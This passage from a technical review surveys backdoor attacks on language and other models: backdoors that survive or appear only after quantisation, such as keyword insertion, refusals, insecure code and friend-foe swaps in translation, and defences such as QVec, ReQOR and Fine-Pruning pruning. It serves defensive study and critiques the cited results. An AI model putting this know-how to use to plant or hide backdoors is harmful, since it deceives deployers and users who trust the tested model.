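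It didn't carry over reliably to other models. Min, Pham and colleagues report these average ASRs for the refusal backdoors and for backdoors that make the model write negatively or positively about a subject:

| Model | Target behaviour | ASR before | ASR at INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Biased sentiment | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Biased sentiment | 57.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 65.5% |
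| Mistral-7B | Biased sentiment | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 83.3% |

They also tested a backdoor that adds a harmless line to generated code. Quantising to INT4 cut its attack success rate from 63.4% to 33.3% in CodeLlama-7B but left it essentially unchanged in the 13B version (73.0% before, 73.5% after).

The effect of quantisation varied even more between individual triggers than the averages show. For refusals in Llama-2-13B, quantisation cut the ASR of the company phrase from 90.9% to zero, while that of the made-up word rose from 91.5% to 93.3%. Without the company phrase, the average fell only from 89.9% to 81.9%. The company phrase backdoor was probably fragile, since brief fine-tuning on 100 clean examples also reduced its ASR to 1.1%. In Mistral-7B, quantisation raised the ASR of the year phrase from 58.3% to 94.2%, so quantising this model as a precaution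 would have strengthened the backdoor.

### A defence that seemed to work on jailbreaks

*BackdoorLLM* also reports that INT4 reduced the average ASR of jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 96.1% to 83.0%. The starting figure is probably a mistake, because all five "no defence" values in the jailbreak results are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for sentiment misclassification. Li and colleagues' own results for jailbreaks without a defence average 84.2%. Against that baseline, quantisation lowered the ASR by about 1 point instead of 13.

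At full precision, the five backdoored models complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests when no trigger was present. The defence results include only the compliance rate with the trigger present. If quantisation also changed the rate without the trigger, the backdoor's net effect could have changed by more than 1 point, or by less.

### Backdoors planted by editing weights

Both of these papers test quantisation as a defence only at INT4. Few results are available for language models at INT8, and these concern an unusual kind of backdoor, planted by changing weights directly instead of by training.

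In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They quantised each model to 4 and 8 bits with the widely used library bitsandbytes. They measured the ASR, and also how often the backdoored and unedited models gave the same answer to an ordinary input at the same precision. This is a good design because it separates damage caused by the edit from the normal effects of quantisation.

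Two models that read text in images gave these results, with a fixed string as the target behaviour:

| Model | Measure | Unquantised | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | ASR | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| PaliGemma | Agreement with unedited model | 97% | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | ASR | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Agreement with unedited model | 97% | 78% | 2% |

PaliGemma's backdoor survived quantisation to 4 bits but not to 8, although lower precision would normally be expected to do more damage. But at 8 bits, both edited models also stopped giving their normal answers. The unedited models still worked at 8 bits, so Dabholkar and colleagues attribute the failure to the edited weights.

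They don't establish how the edits caused the damage, but the size of the rounding step may explain it. By default, bitsandbytes calculates a separate step for each small block of weights at 4 bits and for each whole row at 8 bits. An unusually large edited weight would therefore make rounding coarser only within its block at 4 bits, but across the entire row at 8 bits.

Qwen2-VL at 4 bits is another case where the trigger still did harm despite an ASR of zero. The model no longer produced the attacker's string, but the trigger still corrupted every answer. For one quantised image filter, ASR could not be calculated. The filter labelled every ordinary image "Safe", which was the target answer, so no eligible images were left for testing the trigger.

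Unlike some other edited models, one version of ShieldGemma 2, an image filter, survived quantisation, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and at least 98% agreement at both precisions. Each test used only 50 samples, drawn from the set available during editing. Fresh inputs would give stronger evidence. With only 50 trials, even a true ASR of almost 6% could produce no successes.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports backdoor failures in text-only models after quantisation. The test rounded the weights in each tensor (a block of weights) using a single step size, then converted them back to ordinary numbers. Every model evaluated at 4 bits scored zero for the target text. At 8 bits, Phi-2 scored 0.7 and Phi-4-mini scored 0.0. Phi-2's output no longer contained the exact target, so its score of 0.7 doesn't mean an attack success rate of 70%.

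Only three of the six models in the main test produced the exact target before rounding, so a score of zero afterwards can't show that rounding removed a working backdoor from the other three. The paper acknowledges this, and does not claim that the models remained useful or that the results apply to the formats people normally deploy.

Using a single step size for a whole tensor is very coarse at 4 bits. If the largest weight is 1.0, the step is about 0.14, and every weight smaller than about 0.07 is rounded to zero. If most weights are around 0.02, nearly all of them are lost. Rounding a clean copy of the model the same way would show whether it could still write coherent text. Without that comparison, an attack success score of zero is very little evidence about the backdoor.

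## Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

Quantisation can also activate a backdoor that does nothing in the source model. Write f for the source model, f_Q for its quantised copy, y for the correct answer and t for the attacker's target. On a triggered input τ(x), such a model gives

f(τ(x)) = y, but f_Q(τ(x)) = t

Both models answer ordinary inputs correctly. A tester who runs the exact trigger on the source model will measure an ASR near zero. That measurement is correct, but the source model is not the one that will be deployed.

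Many of these attacks on language models need no trigger in the input, because quantisation itself activates the backdoor. The quantised model might, for example, mention a particular brand in most of its answers. There are then no untriggered inputs to use as a baseline, and the ASR and the false activation rate are the same number. The tester therefore has to compare the quantised model with the same model before quantisation, and with a clean model quantised in the same way.

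### Many source models, one quantised copy

Suppose a model has only two weights and a rounding step of 0.1. One version has the weights (0.34, 0.26) and another has (0.26, 0.34). These weights all lie between 0.25 and 0.35, so they all round to 0.3, and the two versions have the same quantised copy:

| | Weights | Output on the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First source model | (0.34, 0.26) | 0.34 − 0.26 = +0.08 |
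| Second source model | (0.26, 0.34) | 0.26 − 0.34 = −0.08 |
| Quantised copy of either | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |

If a positive output means "friend" and a negative one means "foe", the two source models give opposite answers and their shared copy gives neither. No single answer from the copy could match both sources, so a copy doesn't always answer as its source did.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove the general result that a source model's output can change while its quantised copy stays exactly the same. They take a weight that affects some output and move it within the range that rounds to the same value.

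The proof applies to clean models too, and a change in the fourth decimal place is enough to satisfy it. Only experiments can show whether a source model can pass every test while its copy does what an attacker wants, but a simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1, again with a rounding step of 0.1. If the rounding errors are random, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.9. If every error is close to its maximum of 0.05 and pushes the output the same way, the total is about 50. Rounding could therefore change a deliberately arranged model far more than an ordinary one, which it tends to change only slightly.

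Lower precision gives an attacker more room to change a model's weights without changing their quantised values. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that under LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that keeps unusually large values at higher precision, a weight in Qwen2.5-3B could vary within a range averaging about 0.0007 wide and still have the same quantised value. Under NF4, a 4-bit method, the range was about ten times as wide.

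### Results before and after quantisation, 2021 to 2025

Ma and colleagues' backdoored image classifiers from 2021 had attack success rates (ASRs) of about 1% or less on handwritten digits before quantisation. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested Qu-ANTI-zation, another 2021 attack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. After quantisation, the attack's ASR was 98.2% at 8 bits and 97.5% at 4 bits, about as high as a strong ordinary backdoor's.

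Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. Yang, Tsai and Yu give these results for the same attacks, where FP4 is a 4-bit format based on floating-point numbers:

| Measure and model | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the attacker's keyword, Gemma-2B | 0.07% → 92.9% | 0.07% → 80.4% | 0.07% → 89.3% |
| Unwarranted refusals, Gemma-2B | 1.6% → 25.9% | 2.4% → 60.7% | 2.7% → 39.5% |
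| Secure code, StarCoder-1B | 49% → 2.7% | 76.8% → 3.4% | 79.7% → 4.7% |

The first figure in each pair is for the full-precision model and the second for the quantised model. The full-precision figures differ between formats, presumably because the attackers made a separate source model for each. Yang, Tsai and Yu label the Gemma sources "Original", but those models' MMLU scores also vary with the format, so they are probably the attacked models rather than the untouched one. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, gave little indication of the attack. With the keyword attack under LLM.int8(), the score was 39.0% before quantisation and 39.3% after.

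The three formats in the table round each weight by a fairly simple rule. The most popular GGUF formats, known as k-quants, instead search for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block of weights, and it was unclear whether an attack could cope with that. Egashira, Staab and colleagues tested nine of these formats, from 2 to 6 bits. For each target behaviour they made a single Llama-3.1-8B source model that was meant to work in all nine:

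| Measure | Untampered model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, nine GGUF formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the attacker's keyword | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% |
| Unwarranted refusals | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% |
| Secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3% to 44.4% |

Anyone choosing a coding model by its security score at full precision would have chosen the attacked one. In the 6-bit format, that model wrote secure code only 30.8% of the time, although its MMLU score fell only from 65.6% to 65.5%.

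The evidence is less clear at 2 bits. The MMLU score fell to 52.5%, so some of the insecure code could have come from ordinary quantisation damage. The main results include the untampered Llama only at full precision, so they give no way to separate the effect of that damage from the backdoor's.

### Friend-foe errors in translation

In August 2026 Dardini and colleagues reported attacks on two translation models, NLLB-200-1.3B and M2M100-1.2B. The target behaviour was to swap words such as "enemy" and "ally" when translating from English into Ukrainian. They tested the models on 1,000 synthetic military messages and calculated

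friend-foe error rate = (number of friend-foe terms inverted) / (number of friend-foe terms)

They also measured general translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its words and phrases match those in a reference translation.

| Model | Format | BLEU | Friend-foe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | FP16 (16-bit source) | 22.87 | 0.00% |
| NLLB | LLM.int8() | 17.32 | 55.96% |
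| NLLB | NF4 | 17.17 | 82.27% |
| M2M100 | FP16 (16-bit source) | 33.42 | 0.00% |
| M2M100 | LLM.int8() | 27.13 | 83.32% |
| M2M100 | NF4 | 31.30 | 85.02% |

The last row is the most worrying because BLEU fell by only 2.1 points, which a team might accept as normal for a 4-bit model, yet 85% of the friend-foe terms had the opposite meaning. Testing those terms separately on the quantised model would have revealed the problem.

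The paper's text and table seem inconsistent about when translation quality fell. The text describes a loss of 5 to 6 BLEU points at full precision, but in the table, losses of about that size appear after quantisation: 5.6 and 5.7 points for NLLB, and 6.3 for M2M100 under LLM.int8(). Comparing the source with a clean NLLB would have shown a loss already present at full precision, but detecting a loss caused by quantisation would have required comparing the source with the quantised model. The table has no scores for the untampered models at either precision, so we can't tell from it when the loss occurred or how much BLEU a clean model would lose from quantisation.

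Dardini and colleagues also attacked two general language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, so that quantisation would make their political summaries lean right. A separate classifier scored the summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's average score rose by 0.29 under LLM.int8() and 0.33 under NF4, while Gemma's rose by 0.22 and 0.24 respectively. On questions about politics and law, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 6.2 points.

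The shift is measured from the full-precision model, so it is zero at full precision by definition. A zero shift doesn't mean the source models were neutral, and their last stage of training had used left-leaning text. A rise of 0.33 could take a model from 0.2 to 0.53 or from 0.5 to 0.83, and only the second would be a strong lean to the right. A report should give both scores and the difference.

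All these results come from single training runs of models with about a billion parameters. The synthetic messages used a small set of friend-foe words, which probably made the swap easier to learn than it would be with real messages.

### How much of an attack survives a change of format

An attacker may prepare a model for one format and find that the victim uses another. Dardini and colleagues measure how much of the attack is left with a survival ratio:

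T = attack strength in the format used / attack strength in the format targeted

For the translation models, attack strength is the friend-foe error rate. For the political models, it is a likelihood ratio that is above 1 if the model favours the attacker's side and below 1 if it favours the other side. They aimed every attack at INT8 and then tried three 4-bit formats:

| Model | INT8 (targeted) | NF4 | INT4 and FP4 |
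|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 83.99% | 46.33% (T = 0.552) | 5.12% (T = 0.061) |
| M2M100 | 86.44% | 5.46% (T = 0.063) | about 6.2% (T = 0.072) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.288 | 0.877 (T = 0.681) | about 0.91 (T = 0.709) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.213 | 0.933 (T = 0.769) | about 1.02 (T = 0.838) |

With NLLB, more than half of the attack survived under NF4 and almost none under INT4 or FP4, although all three are 4-bit formats. Whether an attack will survive therefore can't be predicted from the number of bits alone.

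The ratios for Llama and Gemma look high, but they are misleading. A perfectly neutral Llama would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and its T would be 1/1.288, or 0.776. The attacked model's 0.681 under NF4 is lower than that, so the bias towards the attacker's side had disappeared. Dardini and colleagues correct for this by measuring only the part above the neutral point, where m is the likelihood ratio:

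T+ = max(0, m in the format used − 1) / max(0, m in the format targeted − 1)

The denominator of T+ includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For Llama under NF4, the numerator is max(0, −0.123), so T+ is zero. It is also zero for Llama under INT4 and FP4 and for Gemma under NF4. T+ is positive only for Gemma under INT4 and FP4, where it is 0.079.

T+ assumes that a clean model has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If a clean Llama scored 0.80 under NF4, then 0.877 would still be a shift towards the attacker's side, and T+ would miss it. A clean model quantised to the same format gives a better zero point. The same correction works for an ASR:

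corrected survival = (ASR in the format used − clean model's rate in that format) / (ASR in the format targeted − clean model's rate in that format)

An attack with a low ratio can also still matter. NLLB's T was only 0.061, but the model inverted 5.12% of the friend-foe terms. If inversions were independent, a report with 20 such terms would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one inversion. Without a clean model at INT4 for comparison, though, it isn't certain that the backdoor caused those errors.

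M2M100 scored only 8.64 BLEU on the benchmark that accompanies this experiment, compared with 35.36 for NLLB. Its low T under NF4 may therefore be due to the model translating too badly for the backdoor to work. In that case, the result is little evidence of whether the attack would survive in a usable model.

The results for INT4 and FP4 are identical to three decimal places in all four models. The two formats space their levels differently and would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the software may have run the same format under both names. If it did, the experiment compared only two 4-bit formats instead of three.

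These figures also don't match the earlier translation results, because the two experiments used different attack settings. NLLB's error rate under 8-bit quantisation is 55.96% in one and 83.99% in the other, and M2M100's BLEU under NF4 is 31.30 in one and 8.64 in the other. A survival ratio calculated with one figure from each would be wrong. Small changes to the attack can also affect whether it survives. Another version of the NLLB attack kept an error rate of 71.75% under NF4, a T of 0.860, with the same BLEU score. A low T for one version therefore doesn't guarantee that the format is safe.

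### Comparing the source and deployed models

The same comparison is needed when people customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights, since an adapter can behave well on the full-precision model and badly on the quantised one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, tested an adapter that labels requests as safe or unsafe. Their measure is the activation gap:

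activation gap = ASR of the quantised model − ASR of the source model

The attacked adapter labelled 7.33% of the target requests "safe" at full precision and 70.67% under NF4, a rise of 63.34 points. For an untampered adapter, the rate rose 0.34 points, from 7.33% to 7.67%, so ordinary quantisation can't explain the other 63 points. This is better evidence than most of the other experiments provide, because the experiment also tested the untampered adapter in every format.

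Li, Zhu and colleagues also define an audit for a tester who doesn't know the target behaviour but does know which answers are acceptable. The tester divides the inputs into groups, such as types of prohibited request, and runs both models on each one:

new violation rate = (inputs in the group with an acceptable source answer and an unacceptable quantised answer) / (all inputs in the group)

The model fails if any group exceeds the limit the tester set for it. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 requests. Quantisation spoils one answer in each of nine groups and 60 in the tenth, and it corrects 69 earlier mistakes. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the tenth group's new violation rate is 60%, which corrections elsewhere don't offset.

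A reasonable limit depends on how many answers a clean model loses in the same conversion. The groups must be large enough to reveal a low violation rate. The audit can find a backdoor only if one of the groups contains inputs that activate it.

For agents, the comparison has to cover tool calls as well as text. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) tested six tool-using models and measured an ASR of zero at full precision, but 76% to 100% in the quantised format where the attack was strongest for each model and task. When they loaded one of these models from the same file in two ways, it behaved normally at 16 bits and carried out the attack on every probe under NF4. A file hash therefore doesn't identify the deployed model when the software quantises it on loading, so the test record also needs the runtime settings.

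### Defences and their cost

Yang, Tsai and Yu propose a defence called QVec, which moves the source weights away from the values they would round to and then quantises the result. If W is the source model's weights and Q(W) the quantised weights, the adjusted weights are

W′ = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. In the two-weight example, rounding changes (0.34, 0.26) by (−0.04, +0.04). With α = 0.5, the adjusted weights are (0.36, 0.24), which round to (0.4, 0.2). The output on (1, −1) is now +0.2 instead of 0, so it has the same sign as the source model's output. The other source model, (0.26, 0.34), ends up at (0.2, 0.4) with an output of −0.2. The two no longer share a quantised copy. The price is more rounding error. The first weight is now 0.06 from its original value instead of 0.04.

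*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the quantised weights alone and adds a correction. The defender runs the quantised model on harmless text and, at each layer, gives the same input to the full-precision and quantised versions of that layer. The method finds the directions in which their outputs differ most and restores the full-precision result in those directions.

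*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, describes a defence for image classifiers. The method first identifies the class most likely to be the attacker's target. It then trains the source model on a few clean images so that this class scores well below the others on images that don't belong to it, and removes the connections that changed most. The wider gap in scores makes it harder for a trigger or a rounding error to change the model's answer.

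| Defence | Model and attack | ASR before and after defence | Utility before and after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVec | Gemma-2B, keyword, LLM.int8() | 92.9% → 0.07% | MMLU 39.3% → 38.2% |
| QVec | Gemma-2B, keyword, NF4 | 89.3% → 0.07% | MMLU 38.9% → 31.9% |
| QVec | Gemma-2B, refusals, FP4 | 60.7% → 10.3% | MMLU 33.3% → 30.1% |
| ReQOR | Qwen2.5-3B, nine attacks | 14.0–88.2% → 0–3.8% | MMLU 60.7% → 63.7% |
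| ReQOR | Llama-3.2-3B, nine attacks | 12.7–95.1% → 0–1.1% | MMLU 54.8% → 58.0% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | CIFAR-10 classifier, 8 bits | 99.73% → 0.47% | Accuracy 91.62% → 91.15% |

All the "before" figures are for the quantised model with no defence. The nine attacks on each ReQOR model combine three methods with three target behaviours: inserting content, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

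In the second row, QVec removed the keyword, but Gemma lost 7 points on a test where guessing scores about 25%. Seo and colleagues tested QVec on four other models. It kept every ASR below 7% in their Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma and Llama tests, but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9 to 11.4 points across the four models. They were comparing QVec with their own method, but Yang, Tsai and Yu's results also show a loss under NF4.

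QVec's ASRs may also be lower than a real defender could achieve. Its procedure uses the value of α that gives the lowest ASR among those that keep enough accuracy. Measuring ASR requires samples of the attack, which Yang, Tsai and Yu otherwise assume the defender doesn't have. A defender without them could check accuracy but would have to guess how large an adjustment was enough.

ReQOR needs only harmless text, not samples of the attack. It can raise the MMLU score because it restores some of what quantisation lost, although the correction takes extra memory. A smaller version needs about 3.2% more memory. With this version, the highest ASR on Qwen2.5-3B was 5.6% and the MMLU score was 62.4%.

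A much simpler defence did almost as well against the attacks on that model. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights before quantisation reduced every ASR to 3.6% or less, and the model scored 60.2% on MMLU. But with a tenth as much noise, one jailbreak attack still worked 33% of the time. Egashira, Staab and colleagues found that the right amount depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed only the smaller amount to recover its original code security, and the larger amount noticeably reduced its usefulness. Adding noise is easy to try, but a defender who doesn't know the target behaviour can't easily tell whether they have added enough.

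QVec and ReQOR both assume that the full-precision model is trustworthy. If that model already has a working backdoor, ReQOR could restore the backdoor along with everything else, and Yang, Tsai and Yu do not claim that QVec removes ordinary backdoors. Logit-margin repulsion is meant to work against both ordinary and quantisation-activated backdoors. Yang, Xu and colleagues used it to reduce the average ASR across nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while average accuracy fell by half a point. EFRAP, an earlier defence that changes how weights are rounded, did nearly as well against the quantisation-activated attack, with an ASR of 0.6%, but left an average ASR of 89.4% against the ordinary attacks.

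Yang, Xu and colleagues drew their clean images from the test set, which makes the accuracy figures slightly suspect. They used 1% of it, or 100 images, so even if all 100 stayed in the final test, they could have raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. The attack success rate fell by far more than this overlap could explain.

### How likely such an attack is

Someone who publishes a source model usually doesn't control how other people quantise it, and an attack prepared for the wrong format may fail. Liu and Yan tried one of their attacks on two 4-bit methods that they hadn't prepared it for. The ASR was 87% under AWQ and zero under GPTQ, where a weight's rounding depends on its neighbours. Egashira, Staab and colleagues prepared attacks for GPTQ, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the attacker's keyword appeared in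 only 1.1% of answers.

However, the attacker doesn't have to guess a single format, because one source file can cover many of the likely choices, as with the Llama models that worked in nine GGUF formats. These formats are very common. In 2025 Egashira, Staab and colleagues counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Li, Zhu and colleagues prepared their adapters for five 4-bit methods, but the attack also partly worked when they used other quantisation software with formats they hadn't prepared for. In the 4-bit tests with this software, the ASR was between 40% and 78%, compared with less than 8% for untampered adapters. Under LLM.int8() it was only 12% to 16%, compared with up to 6.7% for untampered adapters. The choice of format therefore affects the ASR, but switching to one the attacker didn't expect isn't a dependable defence.

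The attack also depends on nobody testing the quantised model for the target behaviour. Dardini and colleagues point out that such a test would have exposed the attack in all their experiments. Even without a test, users would soon notice some of the published target behaviours, such as mentioning the same restaurant chain in 80% of answers. Insecure code, or a swapped word in a language the user can't read, could go unnoticed for much longer.

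An ordinary backdoor with a secret trigger may be a simpler option for an attacker. It passes most tests of the source model and often survives quantisation. A backdoor that appears only after quantisation is more useful if the attacker expects someone to scan the source model, or wants a behaviour that needs no trigger and would otherwise appear in the first test.

Liu and Yan do not claim that any public model contains a backdoor that appears only after quantisation, and Semgrep knew of no public evidence that any widely used open model had been deliberately poisoned in any way. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for these backdoors than for others, because a team that tests models only before quantisation would not find them.

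## Pruning as a survival test, a defence and an activating step

An attack success rate reported only as "ASR after pruning" could come from a test of whether a trigger survives ordinary compression, an attempt to remove a backdoor, or a model whose backdoor stays inactive until the model is pruned. The same backdoor can also respond in opposite ways to two pruning methods.

The three-neuron classifier from the discussion of rounding is a simple example. Its neuron C responds only to the trigger, and its connection to "aeroplane" has the largest weight in the layer, 0.635. One team might set the three smallest of the layer's six weights to zero, which leaves that connection in place. Another might run ordinary pictures through the model and remove the least active neuron, which is C.

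| | Aeroplane minus bird, no trigger | Aeroplane minus bird, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | −0.058 | +2.483 |
| Three smallest weights set to zero | +0.018 | +1.923 |
| Neuron C removed | −0.058 | −0.058 |

The first team's model now misclassifies the ordinary picture of a bird as an aeroplane, and the trigger still works by a wide margin. The second team has removed the backdoor without changing the ordinary answer. Real networks seldom separate backdoor behaviour from ordinary behaviour this cleanly, which is the main difficulty with pruning as a defence.

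### Survival under ordinary pruning

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* includes control models whose backdoor is active both before and after pruning. The researchers set the smallest half of the weights to zero in four kinds of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The controls kept an attack success rate between about 96% and 99% and lost at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

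This is weak evidence that ordinary backdoors survive pruning, because the researchers trained the controls so that the trigger would also work in their pruned copies. When an attacker poisons a dataset without considering compression, the model gets no such training. The same applies to the paper's controls for 8-bit quantisation, so their high ASR is also weak evidence that ordinary backdoors survive rounding.

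### Fine-Pruning step by step

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the best-known attempt to remove backdoors by pruning, provides better evidence. It reproduced three attacks on image and speech networks. In the first, a face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. In the second, a noise pattern made a network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. The third used a Post-it note on a traffic sign, and any wrong category counted as a success.

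The defence rests on the premise that backdoors use neurons that are idle on clean data. A network that can learn an extra behaviour without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity. Earlier work by Gu and colleagues had found that triggers activated neurons that clean inputs left dormant, and Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their face and speech networks. If the backdoor depends on those neurons, a defender can remove it without knowing the trigger:

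1. Run clean inputs through the model and record each neuron's average output.
2. Remove neurons one after another, least active first, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a limit set beforehand.
4. Retrain the pruned model briefly on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. The first removals changed neither accuracy nor ASR, because those neurons did not respond to any input. The ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the network. Accuracy held during this drop, then began to fall as pruning continued. Removing half of the neurons to save memory would have left all three backdoors in place.

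A defender without the trigger can't measure the drop in attack success rate (ASR) and has to rely on the limit on accuracy loss. With a limit of 4 percentage points, pruning reduced the ASR from 77% to 13% for speech, from 99% to 0% for faces and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### An attack adapted to pruning

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defender to prune. In the resulting models, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, so the defender's early pruning removed only neurons that contributed to neither. In the face network, the ASR dropped only once accuracy was below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 when the attacker had not planned for pruning. In the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high despite pruning.

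Those results are for pruning alone. Retraining on clean data, the last step of the method, changes them completely:

| Network and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, pruning only | ASR, retraining only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, adapted | 99.8% | Falls only below 23% accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, adapted | 78.0% | 13% after a 55-point accuracy loss | 52.0% | 0% |
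| Traffic signs, original | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, adapted | 89.9% | Stays high | 41.9% | 36.6% |

With both steps, clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The adapted face attack that seemed to defeat pruning had an ASR of zero after retraining, and the model's accuracy was 97.7%.

Liu and colleagues explain why pruning and retraining complement each other. Retraining changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates the neuron, so retraining on clean data doesn't change backdoor neurons that stay idle on clean inputs. Pruning removes those neurons. If the backdoor uses neurons that also process clean inputs, pruning misses it, but retraining on clean data alters the shared weights.

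The explanation doesn't fit every result. Retraining alone removed the original face backdoor, even though that backdoor relied on idle neurons. Liu and colleagues also write that retraining works equally well against the adapted attack with or without pruning, but on speech the attack success rate was 52% without pruning and zero with it.

The traffic-sign figures are harder to interpret because the ASR there is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones. The fine-pruned network classified 87.3% of clean signs correctly, so an ASR of 28.8% means it classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly. Some of the errors on triggered signs could come from the note covering part of the sign. Testing a clean network on the same signs would show how many.

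All three networks were convolutional, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the method stops every attack. The outcome can also depend on the training run, as it did with the eight-target backdoor described earlier.

### Removing more neurons from a molecule generator

In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) applied both steps to a model that designs small molecules by gradually refining random atoms and bonds. The backdoor makes the model produce chemically invalid molecules when it starts from the attacker's version of that random input. The ASR is the share of molecules generated from the attacker's input that are invalid, and validity is the share of ordinary outputs that are valid.

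The false activation rate is therefore 100% minus validity, which gives these net effects:

| Neurons removed | ASR | Validity | Invalid without the trigger | Net effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% | 97 points |
| 10% | 95% | 97% | 3% | 92 points |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 3% | 64 points |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 14% | 40 points |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 45% | 2 points |

In the last row, nearly half of the model's outputs are invalid with or without the trigger, so the trigger itself does almost nothing. Both the backdoor and the model's usefulness have more or less gone, although Wang and colleagues describe the 47% as a backdoor that is still partly effective.

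Their broader conclusion still holds, since no row gives a working model without a backdoor. However, removing 20% of the neurons cut the ASR by a third without reducing validity. Retraining on clean molecules without pruning, for up to 100 passes through the data, had left the ASR at 99%, so pruning probably caused most of the drop. The idle-neuron premise seems partly right for this model, in that only part of the backdoor used neurons that ordinary molecules didn't need. The test covered only the simplest of the paper's three molecule datasets, so the proportions could differ for larger molecules.

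### Spiking networks

*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) gave the premise less support. It studied spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. The inputs came from cameras that record changes in brightness as separate events. The trigger changed only the timing of those events, and every poisoned training example kept its correct label.

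They ranked the neurons in one late layer by how often they fired on clean recordings, removed the least active first, and stopped once accuracy fell by 4 points. They did this for two kinds of network on three datasets, with three training runs per combination. In three of the six combinations, the attack success rate did not change. In the other three, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27.

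With only three runs, a 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 4.3 standard errors. The two largest drops are 25 ± 60 points and 28 ± 116 points. Both intervals include zero, so neither drop is evidence that pruning helped. Pruning could still have worked in some runs, since one drop of 82 points and two of 1 point would give a mean of 28 and a standard error of 27.

The attack was also unreliable in the combination with the 28-point average. With one of the triggers, its ASR before any defence was 63%, with a standard error of 31 points, so it probably failed in one of the runs. Pruning can't reduce the ASR of a backdoor that never worked. Showing the ASR before and after pruning for each run would avoid this problem.

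Riaño and colleagues think that pruning failed because the poisoned examples kept their labels. In their account, the network learned the trigger with neurons that already recognised the target class, so the backdoor left no idle neurons to remove. This is plausible, but the pruning results alone can't confirm it. Comparing each neuron's activity with and without the trigger would test it directly.

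They call their defence "pruning" because they left out the retraining, which they expect would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results give some reason to doubt that the backdoor would survive. In the adapted face attack, clean and triggered inputs also shared neurons, and clean retraining reduced the ASR to zero. On the molecule generator, though, clean retraining alone had almost no effect. It is unclear whether a spiking network would respond to retraining like the face model or like the molecule generator.

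For the same reason, nobody should report the pruning stage alone as a result for Fine-Pruning. Against the adapted speech attack, pruning alone lost 55 points of accuracy and left ASR at 13%, while the full method reduced ASR to zero with 98.6% accuracy.

### Fixing the accuracy budget first

A single pruning level can make the same defence look good or bad. The remedy is to measure accuracy and ASR at many levels, plot both, and decide beforehand how much accuracy the model can afford to lose. The main result is then

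reported ASR = ASR at the last pruning level before the accuracy loss exceeds the budget

For the molecule generator, the budget limits the loss of validity instead of accuracy. With a budget of 2 points, pruning stops at 20% of neurons, where the ASR is 67%. With a budget of 12 points, it stops at 30%, where the ASR is 54%. Choosing the pruning level with the lowest ASR would give 47%, but 45% of that model's ordinary outputs are invalid. A real defender couldn't choose this way, because they wouldn't have the trigger needed to measure ASR.

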